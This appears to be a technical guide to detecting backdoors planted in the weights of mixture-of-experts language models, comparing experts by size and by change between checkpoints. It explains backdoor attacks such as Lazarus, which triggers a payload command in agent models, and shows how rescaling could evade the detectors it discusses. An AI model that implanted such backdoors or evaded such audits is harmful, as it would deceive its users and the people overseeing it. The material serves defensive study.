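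In *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025) treated each expert as a black box and proved, under some technical conditions, that only two kinds of change leave the output of a softmax-routed layer the same. One is reordering the experts along with their router rows, and the other is adding the same vector to every router row. The addition shifts all of a token's scores by the same amount, which doesn't affect the softmax. It does affect a sigmoid router like DeepSeek-V3's, because the sigmoid of each score changes by a different amount.

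There is more freedom inside an expert. Write $a_j$ for neuron $j$'s row of the gate matrix, $u_j$ for its row of the up matrix and $d_j$ for its column of the down matrix. The expert's output is a sum over neurons:

$$E(x) = \sum_j d_j \,\mathrm{SiLU}(a_j \cdot x)\,(u_j \cdot x).$$

Again the order doesn't matter, so anyone can shuffle the neurons as long as both rows and the column move together. It is also possible to multiply $u_j$ by any nonzero number $c$ and divide $d_j$ by it:

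$$\frac{d_j}{c}\,\mathrm{SiLU}(a_j \cdot x)\,(c\,u_j \cdot x) = d_j \,\mathrm{SiLU}(a_j \cdot x)\,(u_j \cdot x).$$

This rescaling doesn't work for the gate row, because SiLU is not proportional to its input. SiLU(1) is 0.73, but SiLU(2) is 1.76 rather than 1.46. The rescaling also fails in gpt-oss, which adds 1 to the up product before multiplying.

Rescaling can make an expert look like an extreme outlier in a naive scan. For example, multiplying every up row of an expert by 10 and dividing every down column by 10 makes the up matrix's norm ten times larger, but the expert's output stays the same apart from rounding.

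Before a token's vector reaches the router and experts, the model multiplies each of its 7,168 entries by a learned number called a gain. Doubling one gain and halving the matching column of the router and of every gate and up matrix, including the shared expert's, also leaves the layer's output unchanged. An investigator can remove this arbitrary scaling by multiplying each gain into its matching columns before measuring anything.

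Tran and colleagues match experts first and then the neurons within them, and their method adapts to gated experts as follows.

1. Subtract the average router row from every row if the router uses softmax. Then compute the cosine similarity between each router row in one checkpoint and each row in the other. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. With 256 experts this gives a table of 256 by 256.
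2. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. This is a standard problem, called the assignment problem, and the Hungarian algorithm solves it exactly.
3. Within each pair of experts, score every possible pair of neurons by $\cos(a, a') + \cos(u, u')\cos(d, d')$, and solve the assignment problem again. Rescaling does not affect this score. A negative $c$ flips the sign of both cosines in the second term, so their product stays the same.
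4. Put the second checkpoint's experts and neurons in the matching order.
5. Rescale every neuron in both checkpoints so that $u_j$ and $d_j$ have equal length, choose the sign of $u_j'$ that makes it point the same way as $u_j$ (flipping $d_j'$ with it), and only then subtract.

In the first step, a correct pair should have a similarity close to 1. Two unrelated directions in 7,168 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.01, so the correct pairs should be obvious unless training changed the router a great deal or someone altered it. Tran and colleagues offer a second method that ignores the router and compares the experts' own weights through Gram matrices. A Gram matrix is the product of a weight matrix and its transpose, multiplied here in the order that sums over neurons. Gram matrices do not depend on the order of the neurons, but they do depend on scaling, so gated experts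 need the equal-length step first.

Both methods worked well in small models. In image models with four experts, Tran and colleagues checked all 24 possible orders to find which did the least damage when two separately trained models were blended. The orders their methods chose ranked between second and fifth on average, and they left at most 3.4% of the avoidable damage. These models had started from different random experts, so matching them should be harder than matching a base checkpoint to its descendant. But Tran and colleagues used at most 16 experts per layer and a simpler kind of expert without a gate matrix, so the methods still need to be tested at frontier size.

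Some quantities can be compared without matching neurons or rescaling weights. Rescaling a neuron does not change the length of its gate row or the product of the lengths of $u_j$ and $d_j$. If those lengths are 5 and 2, multiplying $u_j$ by 10 and dividing $d_j$ by 10 makes them 50 and 0.2, but the product is still 10. For a whole expert, the singular values of the gate matrix and of the product $W_{\text{down}}W_{\text{up}}$ also stay the same. These quantities are safer to compare between siblings than the separate norms of the up and down matrices.

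### Checking the preparation

Some mistakes in this process produce plausible numbers, so it is worth testing the software before looking at a suspect model. Subtracting a checkpoint from itself should give exactly zero everywhere. A harder test is to randomly shuffle and rescale a copy of a checkpoint, then match it to the original. The remaining delta should be no larger than rounding error.

With two real checkpoints, the investigator should compare the stored values and scales before converting them. If a tensor's values and scales are the same in both checkpoints, its weights are identical and the investigator can set it aside. Jane Street's unaltered experts would match in this way.

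The number of tensors is another useful check. For DeepSeek-V3 in FP8, where each quantized matrix has a second tensor for its scales, the expected total is:

| Part of the model | Tensors |
|---|---|
| 58 mixture-of-experts layers, with 1,544 each | 89,552 |
| Attention and normalization in 61 layers, with 14 each | 854 |
| Feed-forward networks in the 3 dense layers, with 6 each | 18 |
| Token embeddings, final normalization and output matrix | 3 |
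| Total | 90,427 |

Kruger counted exactly this number in Jane Street's second model, so the count did not include the extra module that predicts several tokens at once.

Counts of weights are less reliable. DeepSeek's page on Hugging Face lists V4-Flash-Base at 292 billion weights and V4-Flash at 158 billion, but DeepSeek's table gives 284 billion for both. This is probably because the files pack two 4-bit weights into each byte and the site counts each pair as one weight. A program that made the same mistake would read every expert incorrectly.

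The size of a delta can reveal a failed match. Two unrelated matrices of equal norm differ by about 1.4 times that norm, because they are nearly orthogonal. If an expert's delta is that large, the investigator should first suspect that the experts are in the wrong order or the format was misread, rather than a backdoor.

The last check is to run the whole comparison on checkpoints that nobody has reason to suspect. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813-NVFP4* is a copy of a DeepSeek model with only the linear operations in the mixture-of-experts blocks requantized. The experts should therefore differ only by rounding, and the attention weights should match exactly. For the effects of real training, Interconnects points to AMD's Instella-MoE, a model with 16 billion weights whose releases include the base checkpoint and several later stages of training. It is small, but an investigator can use it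 to confirm that the matching leaves the experts in their original order and to see how large a delta ordinary fine-tuning produces.

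## Comparing the sizes of experts within one checkpoint

An investigator without a trusted reference can still compare each expert with the others in the same layer and look for any that are unusually large or small.

### Which sizes to measure

The coarsest measurement is the Frobenius norm of each expert's gate, up and down matrices. DeepSeek-V3's routed experts have 44,544 such norms. Keeping the three matrices separate helps because an implant may change only one of them. The adapted BadEdit attack, for example, changed only the down matrices.

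Experts can also be compared by the length of their router rows $e_i$. An expert's score depends on $e_i \cdot x$, so a longer row raises the score further for tokens where this product is positive and lowers it further where it is negative. An implanter could lengthen a row to send triggered tokens to a chosen expert, but they could also turn the row toward the trigger without changing its length.

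The investigator then compares each norm with the same norm in the sibling experts. The robust z-score of expert $i$ is

$$z_i = \frac{v_i - \mathrm{median}(v)}{1.48 \times \mathrm{MAD}(v)},$$

where $v_i$ is the expert's norm and MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of all the norms from their median. The factor 1.48 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. Suppose seven experts have norms of 98, 99, 99, 100, 101, 101 and 130. The median is 100 and the MAD is 1, so the last expert has a z-score of about 20. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation it would score only 2.4, because the outlier inflates both. It is usually better to take logarithms first, so that an expert twice the typical size and one half the typical size are equally far from the median.

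A large change to a single neuron may barely affect a matrix's norm. Suppose all 2,048 columns of a down matrix have length 1 and an implanter makes one of them ten times as long. The norm of the matrix rises by 2.4%, from $\sqrt{2048} \approx 45.3$ to $\sqrt{2147} \approx 46.3$. If the expert's three matrices had equal norms before the change, the norm of the whole expert rises by only 0.8%. The altered column is still ten times as long as the others, so the investigator should also measure every gate row, up row and down column, and record the most extreme neuron in each expert. DeepSeek-V3's routed experts have about 30 million neurons, so some will look extreme by chance, and any threshold has to allow for that.

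Rescaling can disguise the lengths of the up row and the down column but not their product, so a better measure of a neuron's size is

$$p_j = \|a_j\|\,\|u_j\|\,\|d_j\|,$$

the product of the lengths of its gate row, up row and down column. If the investigator first gives $u_j$ and $d_j$ equal length, the tenfold column in the example becomes a row and a column that are each 3.2 times the usual length. Both matrix norms then rise by only 0.2%, but $p_j$ is still ten times the usual value.

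Edits that spread over a whole matrix are harder to find by comparing expert sizes. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026), a language model designed backdoors for small dense models, and 10 of its 17 spread-out edits changed the largest tensor norm by less than 1%.

### The Lazarus experiments

The best evidence for detection without a reference comes from dense models. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) described Lazarus, an attack that edits fewer than ten neurons, and tested ways to detect it. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had found the core idea on its own that February.

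The attack uses dormant neurons in the model's last feed-forward network, which are neurons whose removal barely changes the model's predictions on ordinary text. The attacker assigns one neuron to each payload token and fits its gate row to respond only when the trigger and the earlier payload tokens are present. The attacker then points its down column in the direction that makes the model output the assigned token. When the trigger appears, the neurons fire one after another and produce the payload. In the basic version, the attacker calculates the weights directly and makes the gate and up rows equal. A refined version then trains the same few neurons for 500 steps, with a penalty for changing the model's behavior on ordinary inputs.

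A payload of a few tokens can do a lot of damage if the model is an agent that runs commands, because one short command can download and run a script. In NVIDIA's Nemotron-Terminal-8B, editing seven of more than 12,000 neurons was enough to implant a payload. After fitting on 23 examples, the model predicted the full payload in at least 98.8% of triggered cases and in none of the ordinary ones. Qwen3.6-27B needed more data. Its success rate was 51% after 23 examples and 84% after about 2,400. Normal performance fell slightly, with edited Qwen models completing 42% of a set of terminal tasks, compared with 47% for the original.

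There is a mathematical reason to expect the edited neurons to be large. The size of SiLU's output is never greater than the size of its input, so a neuron's contribution to the output can't be longer than $p_j \|x\|^2$. A neuron that must add a vector of length $w$ to change the next token therefore needs

$$p_j \ge \frac{w}{\|x\|^2}.$$

Zeng and colleagues extended this to payloads of several tokens. If the attacker uses exactly one neuron per token and the contributions are strong and independent enough, every edited neuron must exceed a minimum size. If the attacker spreads the edit across more neurons, the minimum for the largest one falls in proportion to their number. The result does not guarantee that clean neurons stay below the minimum, so their sizes have to be measured.

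They measured it on 114 edited checkpoints and 103 unedited public ones. They trained a logistic regression classifier on 151 of these, using five features computed from the weights, and tested it on the other 66. In the table, AUROC is the chance that a random edited checkpoint scores higher than a random unedited one, so guessing would give 50%. The two alignment features are computed from the same neuron as write magnitude, the one with the longest down column.

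| Feature | What it measures | AUROC | Edited flagged (of 35) | Clean flagged (of 31) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-projection sum | Most extreme robust z-score of $\log p_j$ in the layer | 76% | 29 | 14 |
| Rank agreement | How close one neuron comes to the top or bottom of all three length rankings | 78% | 30 | 10 |
| Both of the above | | 87% | 32 | 10 |
| Write magnitude | Robust z-score of the longest down column, after taking logarithms | 86% | 25 | 5 |
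| Gate and up alignment | Cosine similarity of that neuron's gate and up rows | 89% | 27 | 4 |
| Token alignment | Highest cosine similarity between its down column and any token's output direction | 94% | 27 | 3 |
| Write magnitude and both alignments | | 97% | 28 | 3 |
| All five | | 98% | 32 | 3 |

The combined detector flagged 91.4% of the edited checkpoints and 9.7% of the clean ones. The two features that scan every neuron for unusual sizes found most of the edits, but one also flagged 14 of the 31 clean models and the other flagged 10. Adding the directions of the weights removed most of those false alarms.

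These results probably overstate how well the detector would do on an unfamiliar model. Three false alarms among 31 checkpoints are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 2 to 26%. The edited checkpoints came from three base models and two kinds of trigger, with 19 versions of each combination that all edited the same neurons. The random split put some versions in the training set and others in the test set, so the classifier was tested on near-copies of checkpoints it was trained on. All five features also came from people or language models with information about how the attack worked.

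An attacker could also use rescaling to defeat part of the detector. If they shortened the edited down columns and lengthened the up rows to match, the last three features would be measured on the wrong neuron. Choosing the neuron by $\|u_j\|\,\|d_j\|$ instead should prevent this.

Zeng and colleagues also had two frontier models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, audit every checkpoint. Each session covered one checkpoint and lasted at most two hours. The auditors had no reference weights and no hints about the trigger, payload or location, but they could run the suspect model, so the audits went beyond static analysis.

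| Auditor | Checkpoints | Judged tampered | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Opus 5.5 and Astra were nearly always right when they called a checkpoint tampered. Opus 5.5's clean verdicts were much less reliable, since it cleared 47 of the edited models, and Astra never called a checkpoint clean. False alarms are a bigger problem for Tanveer's scanner, which can also work without a reference. It labeled four of five backdoored checkpoints as backdoored, but labeled the fifth and all 17 clean ones as suspicious. Language models may also do worse on backdoors that come from training rather than direct edits. When Bulut gave a language model a summary of the weight changes in a LoRA adapter, the model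 did not find the backdoor.

### From dense models to experts

The same measurements work on an expert because its neurons have the same three parts. But nobody appears to have tried Lazarus or its detectors on a mixture-of-experts model, so what follows is inference from the architecture.

An edited neuron in a routed expert can act only on tokens routed to that expert, so to produce a payload of several tokens, the attacker would need the router to select the right expert at every step. The shared expert runs for every token, which makes it an obvious place to hide the edit. DeepSeek-V3 has only one shared expert per layer, so an investigator would have to compare its neurons with one another and with those of shared experts in nearby layers.

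The router's weight $g_i$ also multiplies a routed expert's output. If $g_i$ is 1/8, a neuron's $p_j$ must be eight times as large to have the same effect as with a weight of 1. This larger value should make the edit easier to see. But the experts in DeepSeek-V3's last layer have about 526,000 neurons in total, over 40 times as many as the layer that Zeng and colleagues edited in Nemotron, so there are more chances for a clean neuron to look just as extreme.

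Token alignment is most useful in the last layer, where a down column affects the choice of token almost directly. An implant in an earlier layer can act through later layers, so it need not point toward any token.

A backdoor trained into a model may not give any expert an unusual size. BadMoE typically changed the weights of its two experts no more than harmless fine-tuning did, so their norms might look ordinary without the original checkpoint for comparison.

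### Super experts

Clean models also have outliers, which can mislead an auditor. In an early trial by Zeng and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 inspected one edited and one clean Nemotron checkpoint. It found all seven edited neurons in the edited checkpoint, although its instructions happened to name one of them as an example. In the clean checkpoint, it mistook activity from an attention sink for tampering.

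An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that attracts a large share of later tokens' attention regardless of its meaning. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, traced these sinks to a handful of experts, which they call super experts. The router gives the first token an exceptionally high score for these experts. Their down matrices then produce a few enormous values, which remain in the token's vector through most of the later layers and make the token a sink.

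Super experts can be found by running text through a model and recording the largest value in each expert's output. An expert qualifies if that value is in the top 0.5% and more than a tenth of the maximum for the whole model, and if the expert is in a layer where the enormous values form. Qwen3-30B-A3B has three super experts among its 6,144 experts, one in each of three early layers. Their largest output values were 744, 540 and 430, and no other expert exceeded 64.

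DeepSeek-R1 has ten, five of which are shared experts. The boundary is less clear there, since the weakest of the ten reached 67, against a cutoff of 61.6. Su and colleagues count 15,677 experts in R1, or 257 for each of 61 layers, but the first three layers are dense, so the correct total is 14,906.

Removing these few experts ruins the models. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model and test | Original | Super experts removed | Same number of random experts removed |
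|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, average of nine general tests | 70.2 | 55.0 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B in thinking mode, average of five harder tests | 69.4 | 4.0 | 69.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, average of five harder tests | 75.6 | 1.8 | 75.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, MATH-500 | 97.6 | 4.0 | 98.0 |

The damaged models repeated themselves until they reached the length limit on nearly every problem in MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. An investigator who deletes a suspicious expert and sees the model collapse may therefore have found a super expert rather than a backdoor.

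Some experts in the last layer also produce extreme outputs but matter much less than the super experts. Removing three of them from Qwen3-30B-A3B raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 8.70 to 8.71, while removing the three super experts raised it to 59.86. The last-layer outliers also change with the input text, while the super experts stay the same. DeepSeek-R1 has ten such outliers, including the shared expert. Lazarus also edits the last layer, but extreme outputs there are weak evidence of tampering because untampered models produce them too.

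All of these are activation outliers, meaning that their outputs are unusual, but their weights may be ordinary in size. Su and colleagues traced the effect in Qwen3-30B-A3B to a single entry in each of the three super experts' down matrices, and removing those entries was enough to make the model repeat itself. If such an entry were ten times the typical size, it would raise the norm of its column by 2.4% but the norm of the whole matrix by only 0.003%. A norm scan could easily miss it, so it makes sense to record the largest entry of each matrix as well.

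Lazarus neurons have large weights but produce almost no output until the trigger appears, so monitoring activations on ordinary text would probably not reveal them.

Comparing related releases can help identify natural outliers. The same three super experts appear in the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B and in three later versions. A super expert that appears in a suspect model but not in related models deserves a closer look. If all of the models have it, it is probably natural, although a backdoor from pretraining would also appear in all of them.

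Comparisons across model families are less useful because model design affects how strong these outliers are. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), a variant called gated attention reduces both attention sinks and the very large values behind them. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that the developers of LongCat-Flash added a training penalty to suppress them.

### How much clean experts vary

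A robust z-score accounts for the spread among sibling experts, but an investigator should know what causes some of that spread. Most of the published measurements come from model compression research.

In *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees*, Chowdhury, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) ranked experts by the lengths of their router rows to find which could be stored in fewer bits. They then looked for experts containing a neuron whose weights varied unusually widely. In Mixtral, 11 of 256 experts had a maximum neuron variance at least three times that of some expert ranked above them. If the weights average close to zero, a neuron with three times the variance has a weight vector about 1.7 times as long. A scan that treated such a difference as suspicious would flag about 4% of the experts in a clean model.

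Ordinary training can also make router rows differ in length. Chowdhury and colleagues proved, for a simplified model, that fine-tuning lengthens the rows of experts that handle common features more than those of experts that handle rare ones. A row's final length is a good proxy for this growth because routers usually start with very small weights. When the researchers reset the routers of a Switch Transformer and retrained it, ranking the experts by final length gave almost the same order as ranking them by growth.

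Jaiswal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Fantastic Experts in MoEs*, found a matching pattern when they deleted experts from Mixtral. Among criteria that use only the weights, router-row length best predicted which experts the model could lose, and the most dispensable ones had the longest rows. The full model had a perplexity of 7.8. Deleting half the experts by this criterion, with some retraining between rounds, raised it to 10.7, compared with 13.7 when they chose experts at random. So a short router row may belong to an expert that handles rare but important material. BadMoE also favors rarely used experts, so it would be useful to compare a suspicious expert with siblings whose rows are similarly short.

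*A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* (2024) found that the norms of expert outputs grew with depth in Mixtral, grew less in a DeepSeek model and hardly changed in Grok. In the DeepSeek model, the norms also varied more in the last layer. Although these are norms of outputs rather than weights, they are a good reason to compare experts only within a layer.

The link between size and usage is less clear. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) compared the experts that the router selected for a token with those it did not select. In OLMoE, the gate and up matrices of the selected experts responded more strongly in every layer. In a Qwen model this was true only of the gate matrices, and in a DeepSeek model mainly of the up matrices.

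Weight decay might give rarely used experts smaller weights. It shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, and an expert that receives few tokens gets less training signal to offset the shrinkage. But common training algorithms rescale each weight's updates, which could weaken or cancel the effect. No published measurement appears to settle the question. An investigator could test it on a clean model by plotting each expert's norm against how often it runs.

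## Measuring how far each expert moved between base and instruction-tuned checkpoints

An implant may move an expert's weights an unusual distance even if it leaves the expert at an ordinary size. An investigator who has the publisher's base checkpoint can measure that distance for every expert by subtracting the base weights from the instruction-tuned ones.

### Five measures of change

$W_i$ is the set of all weights of expert $i$ in the base checkpoint, and $D_i$ is the difference between the expert's instruction-tuned and base weights after matching and rescaling the neurons.

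| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Relative norm | $r_i = \lVert D_i \rVert / \lVert W_i \rVert$ |
| Changed share | Share of the expert's stored entries that differ between the two checkpoints |
| Alignment | Cosine similarity between $D_i$ and the average delta of the layer's other experts |
| Largest neuron change | Highest value of $\lVert \Delta n_j \rVert / \lVert n_j \rVert$ in the expert, where $n_j$ holds the 21,504 weights of neuron $j$ |
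| Concentration | $C_k$, the sum of $\lVert D_i \rVert^2$ over the $k$ experts that moved most, divided by the sum over the whole layer |

The relative norm is the main measure, but it can miss a change to a single neuron. Suppose an expert's 2,048 neurons are all the same size, ordinary training moves 2,047 of them by 1%, and an implanter moves the last one by 50%. The implanted change raises the expert's relative norm only from 1% to 1.5%, but it raises the largest neuron change from 1% to 50%.

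The share of entries that changed is a separate measure. *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes two edits to the same down matrix of a small dense Qwen model, both aimed at mathematics problems. One edit rewrote a single neuron's column and changed 1,023 of the matrix's 3.7 million entries, or 0.03%. The other spread a small change over the whole matrix but altered only 28% of the entries, because the change to the rest was too small to survive rounding. An investigator should count changed entries in the stored files, since rescaling the neurons alters entries that training did not change.

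Alignment is hard to use because neuron 5 of one expert usually has nothing to do with neuron 5 of another, so averaging their deltas entry by entry means little. Two unrelated deltas with 44 million entries have a cosine similarity of about 0.00015, and clean experts may all score close to zero. The average should also exclude expert $i$. Otherwise, with 256 unrelated deltas of equal size, each has a cosine of 1/16 with the average simply because it is part of it. A delta three times as large as the others would score about 0.18, so the outlier would look like the most typical expert in the layer.

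A better version uses the 7,168 input positions, which have the same meaning for every expert in a layer. The investigator adds up the squared changes in each column of an expert's gate matrix, then correlates these column totals with the layer's average totals. Some evidence suggests that the totals of clean experts should follow a similar pattern. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same small dense model but used different data and algorithms. Of the feed-forward weights that changed in either of two runs, about 58% changed in both, compared with 44% expected by chance. The changes also formed stripes along rows and columns in several matrices. Nobody appears to have checked whether the stripes line up across the experts of one layer.

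Deltas can also be compared with those of other clean fine-tunes of the same base. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, ranked every token by how strongly a delta acts on it. The rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes of a small dense model had a correlation of 0.78, so much of a delta's pattern comes from the base model rather than from what the fine-tuning taught. Because longer training moves everything further, deltas from different releases need rescaling to a common size before they are compared.

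### A layer of 256 experts

Suppose that post-training moves 254 of a layer's experts by about 1% of their norm, and that the other two, which carry an implant, move by 3%. Whether the two stand out depends on how much the clean experts differ from one another. Assume that their movements follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and that all the experts started at the same size. The robust z-score of each altered expert is then about

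$$\frac{3 - 1}{0.1} = 20.$$

For the concentration, the squared movements of the clean experts sum to about $254 \times (1^2 + 0.1^2) \approx 256.5$, and those of the altered pair sum to $2 \times 3^2 = 18$. The pair therefore accounts for $18/274.5 \approx 6.6\%$ of the layer's total squared change. In a clean layer with the same spread, the two experts that moved most would account for about 1.2%.

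Now suppose the two altered experts move by only 1.1%. Their z-scores drop to 1, and about 40 clean experts move further than they do. The two largest movers are probably both clean, so the concentration stays at 1.2%. The table repeats the calculation for a narrower and a wider spread.

| Spread of the clean experts | z-score at 3% | Top-two share at 3% | z-score at 1.1% | Top-two share at 1.1% | Top-two share with no implant |
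|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 points | 100 | 6.6% | 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 points | 20 | 6.6% | 1 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 0.3 points | 6.7 | 6.1% | 0.3 | 2.3% | 2.3% |

Concentration is less sensitive than the z-score. With the narrowest spread, a movement of 1.1% gives a z-score of 5 but hardly changes the top-two share. Concentration is more useful for finding layers where a few experts moved much further than the rest.

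An implant has to be larger than these figures suggest to stand out. An altered expert also moves by the ordinary 1%, and two unrelated changes are nearly at right angles, so the squares of their sizes roughly add. An expert that ends up at 1.1% therefore carries an implant of $\sqrt{1.1^2 - 1^2} \approx 0.46\%$, almost half the size of the ordinary change. In DeepSeek-V3, which has 14,848 routed experts, the most extreme clean expert would reach a z-score of about 4 by chance. With a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, an altered expert would have to move by 1.4% to match it, which takes an implant of 0.98%, about as large as the ordinary change from post-training.

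All of this depends on an invented spread. No published measurement seems to give the real spread for a frontier model, and it might be wide for several reasons.

### Busy experts and idle ones

A routed expert learns only from the tokens it receives, so one that handles more of the post-training data may move further. The busiest OLMoE expert that Wang and colleagues altered in their BadMoE experiments handled nearly six times the average number of tokens on one task. If its updates all pointed the same way, it would move nearly six times as far as the average expert. If they pointed in random directions, they would partly cancel, and the distance would grow with the square root of the number of tokens, to about 2.4 times the average. In the example layer, even the smaller figure would give a clean expert a z-score of 14.

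*Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) provides some indirect support for this argument for normalizing by token count. In OLMoE's first layer, the three experts with the largest neuron norms responded most to common words like "the" and "a", while the three with the smallest responded most to rarer words like "Ireland" and to word fragments. The paper compared the norms of only these six experts after pretraining, so the result is weak evidence about how far post-training moves experts.

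The training algorithm may weaken the link between how many tokens an expert receives and how far its weights move. Adam, a very common algorithm, divides each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradients (the values used to determine which way to move it). An expert with few tokens and small gradients can therefore still receive nearly full-sized updates. *Excitation* (2026) describes rarely selected experts as under-trained, with sporadic updates that depend on small, noisy samples.

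*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) tested a related rule, which multiplies the experts' learning rate by the square root of the share of experts that run for each token. With 4 of 64 experts running, the experts' rate is a quarter of the main one. The rule did not improve the best loss (prediction error), which was 2.878 with it and 2.873 without it. The paper suggests that Adam, specialized routers and correlations between experts may all break the rule's assumptions. The test concerned learning rates rather than distances moved, but the same complications apply to a delta.

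It therefore makes sense to estimate the relationship instead of assuming it:

1. Run the base model on text that resembles the post-training data, and count how often the router picks each expert.
2. Within each layer, fit a line that predicts $\log r_i$ from the logarithm of that count. A slope of 1 means that movement grows in proportion to tokens, a slope of 0.5 fits the square-root rule, and a slope of 0 means that usage makes no difference.
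3. Compute the robust z-scores from each expert's distance to the line.

This could reveal implants that the raw figures hide. Suppose the square-root rule holds, and an expert that moved by 1.1% received only a ninth of the average number of tokens. The line predicts a movement of 0.33%, so the expert moved more than three times as far as expected. BadMoE targets little-used experts, which would then make its implants easier to detect. But if the true slope is zero and the investigator divides by the square root of usage, every little-used expert in a clean model will look suspicious.

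Counting the tokens each expert receives does not take much text. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Let the Expert Stick to His Last* that 32 samples of 4,096 tokens each were enough to identify the experts most relevant to a task. In DeepSeek-V3, that much text would give each expert an average of 4,096 tokens.

The main difficulty is choosing which text to count tokens on, because the investigator does not know what the publisher trained on. Wang, Chen and colleagues compared the six most-used experts per layer across pairs of samples. Pairs from the same task shared nearly all six, while pairs from different tasks shared almost none. An investigator who counts tokens on mathematics problems for a model whose post-training was mostly code could therefore correct the wrong experts.

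Routing can also shift during post-training. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) found this for ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers. The base model's counts may therefore be out of date by the end of post-training. An investigator can partly address this by repeating the correction with several plausible kinds of text and keeping the experts that look unusual every time. All of this requires running a model, so it goes beyond static analysis, although the investigator can run the base model instead of the suspect one.

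### Fine-tuning that changes a few experts on purpose

Expert-specialized fine-tuning (ESFT), developed by Wang, Chen and colleagues at DeepSeek, produces a delta as concentrated as a targeted implant's. The developer counts expert usage on a sample of the new task, then ranks each layer's experts by their share of the tokens or of the router's weights. The developer then selects the top experts that together account for a set portion of the total (20% for tokens, 10% for router weights). Training changes only those experts and leaves the router, the attention weights and all the other experts frozen.

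DeepSeek-V2-Lite has 66 experts per layer, including two shared ones. The method trained an average of 2 to 15 experts per layer, depending on the task. The table gives average scores on mathematics, code and four specialized tasks.

| What training changed | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 33.6 |
| All weights | 51.0 |
| Experts chosen by router weight | 50.2 |
| Experts chosen by token share | 49.4 |
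| The same number of random experts | 45.8 and 46.6 |

The method is attractive enough that *ExpertWeave* (2025) presents a system for running many such fine-tunes efficiently. A supplier could have good commercial reasons to deliver a checkpoint in which only 5 to 15% of the experts moved.

An investigator could check whether the experts that moved are the ones the advertised task uses most. A match would be reassuring but not conclusive, since BadMoE also worked with heavily used experts. A mismatch would not prove malice, because fine-tuning random experts still produced most of the improvement. Training only the shared experts also worked fairly well, with an average score of 47.4.

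When more than half the experts in a layer are frozen, with a delta of zero, the median and the median absolute deviation are both zero, so the robust z-score would require dividing by zero. In that case, the investigator should list the experts that moved and compare them only with one another.

### Why reinforcement learning leaves most stored weights unchanged

The share of weights that changes depends heavily on the kind of training. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, in which a model typically learns from scores on its own answers. They found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights were unchanged, compared with only 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues found a similar gap with a stricter test, and both studies included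 a mixture-of-experts model.

| Checkpoints compared | Type of model | Training | Unchanged weights | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 base and R1-Zero | Mixture of experts | Reinforcement learning | 86.0% | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B and UloRL-A3B | Mixture of experts | Reinforcement learning | 91.7% | Zhu and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B-Base and Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | Dense | Supervised fine-tuning | 0.6% | Zhu and colleagues |
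| Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT and Klear-Reasoner-8B | Dense | Reinforcement learning | 69.5% | Zhu and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a fine-tuned copy | Dense | Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own selected answers | 91.2% | Mukherjee and colleagues |

Rounding explains much of this. Zhu and colleagues used a learning rate of one millionth in their own runs, and Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. Near 0.02, neighboring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight of that size needs about 60 steps in the same direction before its stored value changes. In *AuroraRL* (2026), only 1.27% of the weights that a single training step moved in Qwen3-8B still differed after conversion to bfloat16. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) found that about 99% of stored weights stayed the same at each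 step in dense models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared.

The training data also affects how many weights change. Mukherjee and colleagues found that training on text close to what the model would have written leaves most weights unchanged, even in supervised fine-tuning (last row of the table). Training on unfamiliar text changes most of them.

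A release that went through both stages will probably show a dense delta from its base, because the supervised stage changes nearly everything. If the publisher also released the checkpoint from between the two stages, comparing it with the final one leaves fewer background changes. Two experts in which most entries changed would then stand out among siblings that are 90% unchanged, even if their relative norms were ordinary. This comparison could reveal an implant that someone trained in late with unfamiliar text, but it would miss one from the supervised stage.

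How changed weights are counted also matters. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Zhu and colleagues point out that under this rule, a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 counts as unchanged. An investigator can avoid the problem by comparing the stored bits.

### Measured distances in the DeepSeek family

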